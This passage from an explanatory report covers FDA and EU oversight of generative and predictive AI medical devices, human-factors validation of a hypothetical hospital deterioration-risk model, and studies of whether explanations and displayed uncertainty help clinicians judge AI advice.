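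The paper suggests judging risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts. At the low end it gives information without directing anyone, then it directs someone to act, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the high end it acts alone. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples:

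| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Informs or advises | Using hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should" or adds "talk to your doctor". Changing the wording alone therefore doesn't lower the risk. A conversation can also start with general information and end with an instruction, so the FDA would assess realistic exchanges from beginning to end. A system would count as harmful if it sent everyone to hospital or if it reassured people who needed to go.

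Testing would have two stages, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The first, benchmarking, would run the finished product through large sets of test cases without involving patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a company would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. They include recognising emergencies, staying within the product's purpose, calculating drug doses and communicating clearly. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Testers would also repeat and reword questions, and compare results across dialects, accents and levels of literacy.

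The paper mentions some known problems with benchmarks. Public test questions may have been in the model's training data, scores may be too close to the maximum to distinguish between products, and the questions may not represent real patients. The paper would allow another language model to grade the answers if it met the same independence requirement as human graders.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the results hold with real users and patients. Innolitics describes five methods, in order of increasing rigour:

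1. running the product on past patients' data;
2. a silent trial, which the FDA calls shadow deployment;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases;
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

Some products might not need the fifth. For questions with no single right answer, the paper suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician in practice.

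### Disagreements in the comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some of the disagreement is older than the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, thought the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its approval routes.

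The biggest dispute is over whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and so has a stake in the answer, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch measures one version in one population, costs money before the product has earned any, and can't catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested such a trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

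Monitoring is necessary, particularly when the supplier of an underlying model can change it without the device maker's involvement. But monitoring finds failures after patients have encountered them, whereas a silent trial caught the Toronto kidney model's fault beforehand. It would be better to accept less evidence from expensive prospective studies where a silent trial can answer the same question.

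The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria for placing a product on them. The Chamber worries that companies will design products to fall just inside a lower-risk category. It also opposes testing a product's general "competency" and asks instead for results on specific tasks, including where the product fails. This seems right, because an overall score can hide a dangerous weakness. The Chamber and the FDA may disagree less than it seems, since the FDA would already choose benchmarks to suit each product's use.

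The Chamber also objects to treating a product as riskier simply because patients use it. The FDA does so because patients often can't check the output. The Chamber replies that a tool that collects points to discuss at the next appointment is much safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. That is true, but the axis for how directly the software guides action already accounts for much of the difference.

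Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups have asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best placed to evaluate them. Developers have the training data and the test results, but they may not know that a hospital has changed its image format or that its blood tests arrive late, so hospitals can't leave all of the evaluation to developers.

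Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative tools count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk requires or how the levels relate to the existing device classes. The law firm expects that formal policy could take months or years.

The paper also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of a general-purpose model could give the FDA confidential information about the model, for example in a model card. Device makers could then refer to the file with permission. The agency admits that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

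### Disclosure duties in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the product, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. The instructions for use must cover the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. The maker can combine this material with the file it already keeps under device law.

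As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. In December, it also proposed a revision of the device regulation that would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would no longer apply directly.

In the United States, a separate rule, HTI-1, covers companies that sell certified electronic health record software. Since January 2025, it has required them to show users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including the intended use, uses to avoid, the training data, outside validation and measures of fairness. The rule applies to tools like the Epic Sepsis Model whether or not the FDA regulates them, but it sets no minimum standard of performance. In December 2025, the Department of Health and Human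 Services proposed removing these disclosure requirements, but it would have to issue a final rule to do so. Hospitals can protect themselves against a repeal by writing the same list into their purchase contracts.

### Reporting guidelines and disclosure audits

TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model, covers much of the same ground as these rules. Researchers who follow it report where their data came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing values, how well the model ranked patients and matched observed risks, and what they did about fairness. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a paper can satisfy every item even if its model is bad.

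PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the model and the study. It covers the patients and data sources, the predictors, the outcome, the analysis, and whether the study applies to the reader's setting. A reviewer using it should object if the invented hospital used the same 10,000 admissions to recalibrate its model and to evaluate the result.

Companies disclose much less than these tools call for. In addition to the gaps in age and ethnicity data described earlier, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than half of the public summaries for 692 FDA-authorised AI devices gave detailed results of performance studies. A 2025 audit, *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices*, scored 1,012 devices on 17 items, such as the source of the data and the accuracy of the model. The average score was 3.3 out of 17, and more than half of the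 devices had no reported performance figure. Scores rose by less than one point after the FDA and its partners published principles for good practice in 2021.

Both audits relied on public documents, and companies may have given the FDA much more in confidence. A hospital choosing a product usually has only the public documents, so it should ask the company for any missing results, including calibration, before signing a contract.

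## Preparing for human-factors and usability evaluation

Human-factors evaluation tests whether the intended users can use a device safely and effectively in realistic conditions. Usability evaluation is broader and also covers speed and satisfaction. A complete model card does not replace either evaluation, because nurses may never open it. Much of the preparation can happen before any clinician sees a live prediction, because the team already knows where its model fails and can build those failures into the tests.

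### Critical tasks and the use-related risk analysis

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) sets out the usual process in the United States. The agency finalised the original in 2016. According to the human-factors firm Research Collective, the August 2026 revision updated the definitions and documentation advice but left the process largely unchanged.

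A team begins with a task analysis, which breaks the use of the device into steps. For a hand-held blood glucose meter, the FDA lists seven steps, which start with inserting the test strip and end with reading the value, interpreting it and deciding what to do next. A person can fail at a step by not noticing something, misunderstanding it or doing the wrong thing. With a risk model, most of the danger comes from errors in interpreting the output and deciding what to do, steps that an observer can't see directly.

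A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user did it wrongly or not at all. Only the severity of the harm matters, so a task is critical even if the error is rare. To find such errors, a team can do a failure mode and effects analysis, going through the tasks and listing how each could go wrong. It can also do a fault tree analysis, starting from a harm, such as a patient dying untreated, and working back to possible causes, such as a silenced alarm or a nurse who took the absence of an alert as reassurance.

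The team records the results in a use-related risk analysis, a table with a row for every user task, critical or not, and updates it whenever it discovers a new hazard. Each row also states how the team will reduce the risk. The best way is to change the design so that the error can't happen, and the second best is to add a protective measure, such as an automatic warning. Training and written information, such as a sentence on a model card, are the weakest protections, because people forget their training and may not have the instructions with them.

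### Early design tests and the final validation test

Users often make errors that analysts didn't expect, so analysis needs to be supplemented with formative evaluation, which is testing with users while the design can still change. A first round might need only five nurses and a paper sketch of the screen. The nurses can think aloud as they work, and one who says "22%, so he's probably fine" reveals a misunderstanding that measuring the model's accuracy would not detect. Later rounds can use working software and simulated patients. Company staff can take part, though they may know the device too well to make the mistakes ordinary users would.

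The final human-factors validation test uses the finished design in realistic conditions and includes every critical task. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group. The nurses who receive the alerts and the doctors they call would probably count as two groups. Participants get the same training as real users and normally can't be employees of the company. They don't think aloud this time, because people don't do that at work. The team has to define success for each task before the test.

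A usability test with 15 people is enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If one nurse in ten would make a particular error, a test with 15 nurses has a 79% chance of showing it at least once. If one in 50 would make it, the chance is 26%. If all 15 nurses perform a task correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

The FDA wants the test to reveal no errors that could cause serious harm and could be prevented or reduced by a better design. It sets no pass mark such as 90%. If the test does reveal such an error, the company has to provide test data showing that its fix works, not just promise clearer instructions or more training.

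### The FDA's May 2026 guidance

Companies have often been unsure how much of this work to send to the FDA. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), which the agency published on 29 May and began to apply on 1 August, sorts submissions into three categories. Category 1 needs only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 adds a description of the users, the interface and known problems, and a rationale for leaving out a validation test. Category 3 needs a full report with the use-related risk analysis and the validation results. Four decision points lead to a category:

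| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an existing device, or a new one with much the same interface as the company's earlier device? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does anything change in the interface, users, uses, environments, training or labelling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Go to D | Category 2 |
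| D | Should the company submit validation test data, given the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

Point D is new. Under the 2022 draft, any "yes" at point C led straight to category 3 (Lenz, 2026, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*). Now a company can argue that its device has a long history of safe use, a simple interface and controls that still work. A new finger-pricking lancet has critical tasks but falls into category 2, because it is simple and resembles products that have been on the market for years. An implanted drug pump whose programmer gets a new touchscreen falls into category 3, because the interface is complex and users are known to have made errors with such devices.

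At a public meeting in July, an FDA official said that the weight of each of the three considerations depends on the device, and that the agency also looks at factors such as users' characteristics and the clinical effect of an error. He said the FDA had not defined a "complex" interface because features such as AI keep changing what the word means. Lenz notes that companies and reviewers may therefore disagree about whether a history of safe use can outweigh complexity.

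If a company wanted to sell the invented deterioration model, it would answer no at A and yes at C. At D, the model's interface for monitoring patients would be new and have no history of use, so the company should expect category 3.

One of the FDA's examples for category 1 should be applied with care. In it, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but keeps the same interface, users and labelling, so it sends only a short summary. However, changing an algorithm can alter how far people should rely on it even when the screen looks the same, as recalibration did for the invented model. The labelling should change to reflect this, which would make the answer at B "yes", but a company that considers only how the screen looks could miss it.

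The categories determine what a company submits, not what it tests. In Lenz's experience, FDA reviewers expect to see human-factors study results, so a company in category 2 should be ready to provide them.

### Finding, understanding and applying the information

An AI device can mislead people even if none of its tasks is critical. The FDA's 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices has an appendix on usability for companies that don't have to submit a validation report. If a company relies on information to control a risk, it should show that users can find, understand and apply that information when making clinical decisions. The appendix covers any potential risk from misuse or misreading, while the human-factors guidance concentrates on serious harm.

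The extra attention is needed because users often can't check an AI output themselves. According to the draft, checking is harder when users have little training in reading model outputs or must act urgently, and when the model has no evident biological basis or changes through updates. The deterioration model meets at least the first two conditions. For more complex devices, the FDA suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted each output and what they did next.

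The team needs to test separately whether nurses can find, understand and apply the information, and asking them whether the screen is clear tests none of these. To check whether nurses can find information, the team could ask them how old the patient's lactate result is. To check understanding, it could show them a risk of 32% and ask how many of 100 such patients would deteriorate. Testing whether they can apply the information requires a case in which they have to act, because someone might answer the first two questions correctly and still ignore the information when three other patients need help.

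### Turning pre-clinical results into test cases

A team should fix the faults it can before testing with users. The remaining faults show which cases to include:

| Pre-clinical result | Test case | A safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration: patients over 75 with a predicted risk of 12.5% deteriorate 18% of the time | An 80-year-old at 12.5%, below the alert threshold, who looks unwell | The nurse acts on the patient's condition despite the low score |
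| Uncertainty: the interval runs from 12% to 31% because there is no lactate result | A patient at 20% whose lactate would change the risk to 10% or 50% | The nurse doesn't settle the matter on the 20% and asks the doctor about a lactate test |
| Unfaithful explanation: the list puts heart rate first, but the prediction depends mostly on someone having ordered a test | A stable patient with a routine test order, a high score and a sensible-looking list of reasons | The nurse examines the patient and doesn't take the list as proof |
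| Weak subgroup: only 40 patients under 40 deteriorated in the held-out data | A 30-year-old with worsening signs and no alert | The nurse calls a doctor |

The third case is hard to write because an obviously wrong explanation doesn't test whether clinicians read explanations critically. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the inputs and their contributions in explanations of insulin doses, then asked experts to remove any combination that could occur in a rare but real patient. Clinicians chose doses for ten cases with these explanations, without knowing they were faulty. This method can test critical reading, but shuffled explanations look less plausible than a heat map that marks the correct lung for the wrong reason. A team should therefore also use the convincing errors that its own faithfulness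 tests uncovered.

The subgroups where the model performs poorly matter for the first live study as well as for the simulated cases. The team should recruit enough of these patients for the study, or at least count them as they arrive, and ask the staff who treat them about the alerts.

Most cases should be ones the model gets right. Participants who saw only wrong outputs would soon stop trusting the system and would look safer than they are, while someone who saw only correct outputs could get a perfect score by agreeing with everything. The team should count how often people accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, since improving one rate can worsen the other.

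### A worked scenario: the patient without an alert

After recalibration, the invented model misses 340 of the 500 patients who deteriorate, and its evidence is thinnest for patients under 40. A nurse who believes that a patient without an alert is safe could therefore make a fatal mistake. The row for this task in the use-related risk analysis might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| User task | Decide whether to call a doctor for a patient who is getting worse but has no alert |
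| Possible use error | The nurse takes the missing alert as reassurance and waits |
| Hazardous situation | A deteriorating patient goes without treatment |
| Potential harm | Septic shock, organ failure or death |
| Severity | Highest level |
| Critical task | Yes |
| Risk controls | No "low risk" label; the ward's usual rules for calling a doctor on the same screen; training |
| Validation method | Simulated ward with 15 nurses |
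| Pass criterion | The nurse calls a doctor within ten minutes of the change, without a hint from the moderator |

The FDA's table has no column for the pass criterion, but the table is a convenient place to record it because the team has to set the criterion beforehand.

In the simulation, each nurse looks after four patients while a phone rings and an alert sounds for one of them. Another patient, a 30-year-old man, had bowel surgery two days ago. His predicted risk is 5%, so he has no alert. His breathing rate then rises from 18 to 28 breaths a minute, and he says he feels terrible.

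The team first compares two displays in a formative test. One shows a green label reading "Low risk: 5%". The other shows no colour or number for patients below the threshold and puts the ward's rules for calling a doctor at the top. Suppose three of the eight nurses who see the green label delay calling a doctor, while all eight who see the other display call in time. The groups are too small to prove a difference, but the three nurses' explanations would help the team decide. If all three mention the green label, the team should remove it.

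In the final test, 14 of 15 nurses call a doctor and one waits. That success rate alone isn't enough to pass, so the team has to ask the nurse why she waited. If she says the empty screen reassured her, the design contributed to a potentially fatal error, and the team has to change it and test again. Running the scenario with nurses who have only the usual observation chart also helps, because if just as many of them wait, the software may not be the cause.

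### What early live studies should report

A simulation can't reproduce every problem on a real ward, so the next step is a small live study. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a guideline on what researchers should report about such a study. The team developed its 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones with 151 experts from 18 countries.

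DECIDE-AI treats users as study participants alongside patients, so researchers should describe how they recruited and trained users. They should state the system's version, its inputs, how it handled missing data, what users saw on the screen and when in their workflow they saw it. The results should include how often users consulted the system, how often they agreed with it, why they did not follow its recommendations when they disagreed and whether it changed their minds. Researchers should also report errors, risks and harm to patients, along with usability evaluation results and how performance changed as users gained experience.

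For the deterioration model, a report of "82% agreement with alerts" would be incomplete without the reasons nurses ignored the other 18% and an assessment of whether they were right to.

DECIDE-AI allows a team to change the system during the study, as long as it reports each change, the reason and any effect on the results. A comparison group is optional, because a small study usually can't measure effectiveness. The checklist has no item for interpretability or for users' trust, so a team can complete it without reporting whether anyone understood the explanations. The experts considered both topics but found no accepted way to measure them, and some doubted whether interpretability matters to an output's clinical value.

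### Experiments on explanations

A large early experiment showed that explanations may do little to protect users from a bad model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reported that they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease was the cause.

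Clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline with a standard model and its explanations, but fell by 11.3 points with a systematically biased model. The explanations did not reduce that harm. They were image-based, so they shared the weaknesses of heat maps described earlier.

That study finished in January 2023, but several newer ones also found that explanations add little beyond the prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the last gain was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in that order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The review judged only 8 of its 51 studies to be at low risk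 of bias.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested an assistant with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their confidence rose significantly but their diagnostic accuracy did not. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so many would have done better by accepting its answers.

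Other results favour explanations. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) studied eight professionals who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. Each worked without AI, with a black-box assistant, and with a transparent one that displayed its confidence and the signals behind each prediction. When they used the AI to review marks they had already made, the transparent version improved performance by a median of about 30% over the black box. The review took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. Seven of the eight would adopt the system with few or no changes.

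This evidence is unusually realistic because each participant worked through about twelve hours of recordings. But there were only eight participants, and the researchers scored them against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI. Following the AI would therefore tend to improve a participant's score even if the standard was wrong.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a favourable result, but its experiment has a more basic weakness because the AI's advice was always correct. An explanation that persuaded people to accept anything would have improved accuracy just as much. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, makes the same criticism and rates the overall evidence for better diagnostic performance as low-certainty.

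Better support comes from a study covered by *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review. The researchers varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and clinicians who saw explanations were better at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. Of the review's 57 studies, 11 reported that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence, but three of those 11 also found signs of problems such as over-reliance, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short.

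Explanations can therefore help, but a team can't assume that its own explanations will. Timing may matter as much as content. The sleep professionals benefited most when they had formed their own view first. A team could easily arrange this for a review of recordings, but not for an alert about a patient nobody was worried about.

### Experiments on displayed uncertainty and wrong advice

Warning users that a prediction is uncertain doesn't reliably stop them from accepting it. Wang and colleagues showed five medical experts nine blood-cell images, each with an AI classification and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine classifications were wrong, and the experts agreed with the wrong ones in 12 of 30 responses (40%). Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty scores, which would have misled anyone who relied on them. The test was tiny, but its design is worth copying because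 it included errors that the uncertainty scores didn't flag.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a more favourable result. Nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines on spine scans, with and without an uncertainty display. With it, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. But these figures don't show whether the physicians caught more errors. A good uncertainty display should raise trust in reliable outlines and lower it in unreliable ones, so an average increase could be a good or a bad sign.

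Clinicians can doubt wrong advice and still follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations. A questionnaire on trust would not have measured these decisions, so a team has to record whether participants accept or reject each recommendation.

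Wrong AI advice can lower clinicians' accuracy more than correct advice raises it. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested 223 dermatologists on 24 classifications each, before and after seeing the AI's opinion. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. Overall accuracy still rose from about 63% to 65% because the advice was usually right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't. Some of that gap may reflect harder cases, but the clinicians' confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

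Clinicians can still benefit from AI despite these problems. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation with deliberately difficult cases, doctors with an AI assistant more often had the right diagnosis among their top three. The benefit was concentrated in harder cases and among doctors who did less well alone. The researchers also saw a possible sign of over-reliance when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but it was not statistically significant.

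### Whether better preparation leads to better use

Bakumenko and colleagues' proposal rests on the idea that better pre-clinical work leads to better use of AI by clinicians. For that to be true, four things have to hold:

1. The work has to improve the system or the team's knowledge of it. The evidence for this is good. Recalibration can correct predicted risks, swapping parts of images has exposed shortcuts, and a silent trial caught the fault in the Toronto kidney model.
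2. Clinicians have to notice and understand what the team shows them. This depends heavily on the design. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) concluded from a study with expert users that the placement, timing, prominence and level of detail of explanations determine whether they help. It recommends simple wording, examples and a suggested action for uncertainty. Planning shifts is less urgent than treating patients, so a ward may need even simpler displays.
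3. The information has to change decisions for the better. Here the experiments conflict, and those with the most favourable results are small or leave out wrong advice.
4. Better decisions have to help patients. Few clinical AI systems have been through trials that could show this, and none of the experiments above measured patients' outcomes.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The setting was simplified, and the researchers didn't say whether the AI had passed any tests, so participants may have assumed it was reliable. Still, a hospital shouldn't count on clinicians to make up for poor preparation by discovering a system's miscalibration on the job.

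Most of these experiments also compare an explanation with no explanation, or a displayed uncertainty with none. They don't test the claim behind pre-clinical work, which is that faithful explanations lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones, and calibrated risks to better decisions than miscalibrated ones. The insulin study comes closer because it gave clinicians both real and deliberately faulty explanations. If clinicians made equally good decisions with both, faithfulness would matter for finding bugs but not for clinicians' decisions.

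The claim is more convincing for work that changes what the system does. Recalibrating the invented model raised its net benefit by changing which patients triggered alerts, and the nurses didn't have to understand calibration. A fallback rule that stops the system when vital signs are missing works the same way. But a more faithful list of reasons helps at the bedside only if someone reads it and draws the right conclusion. This distinction matches the FDA's preference for changing the design over adding information, and a small team could use it to decide what to do first.

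Kraft and colleagues cite reviews which found that only about 20% of evaluations of explainable AI involve users, and only about 5% test real users on their real tasks. No published study appears to have followed a set of projects from preparation to patients' outcomes. Such a study would be hard to interpret, because a well-funded hospital can afford both careful preparation and good training, and the training might explain more of its results than the preparation does.

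A smaller experiment could answer part of the question now. The invented hospital could randomly assign nurses to see the same simulated patients with either the original or the recalibrated risks, and with either a faithful or a shuffled list of reasons. It could count visits, calls to doctors and missed deteriorations in each group. No patient would be at risk, and the team would already have most of the material.
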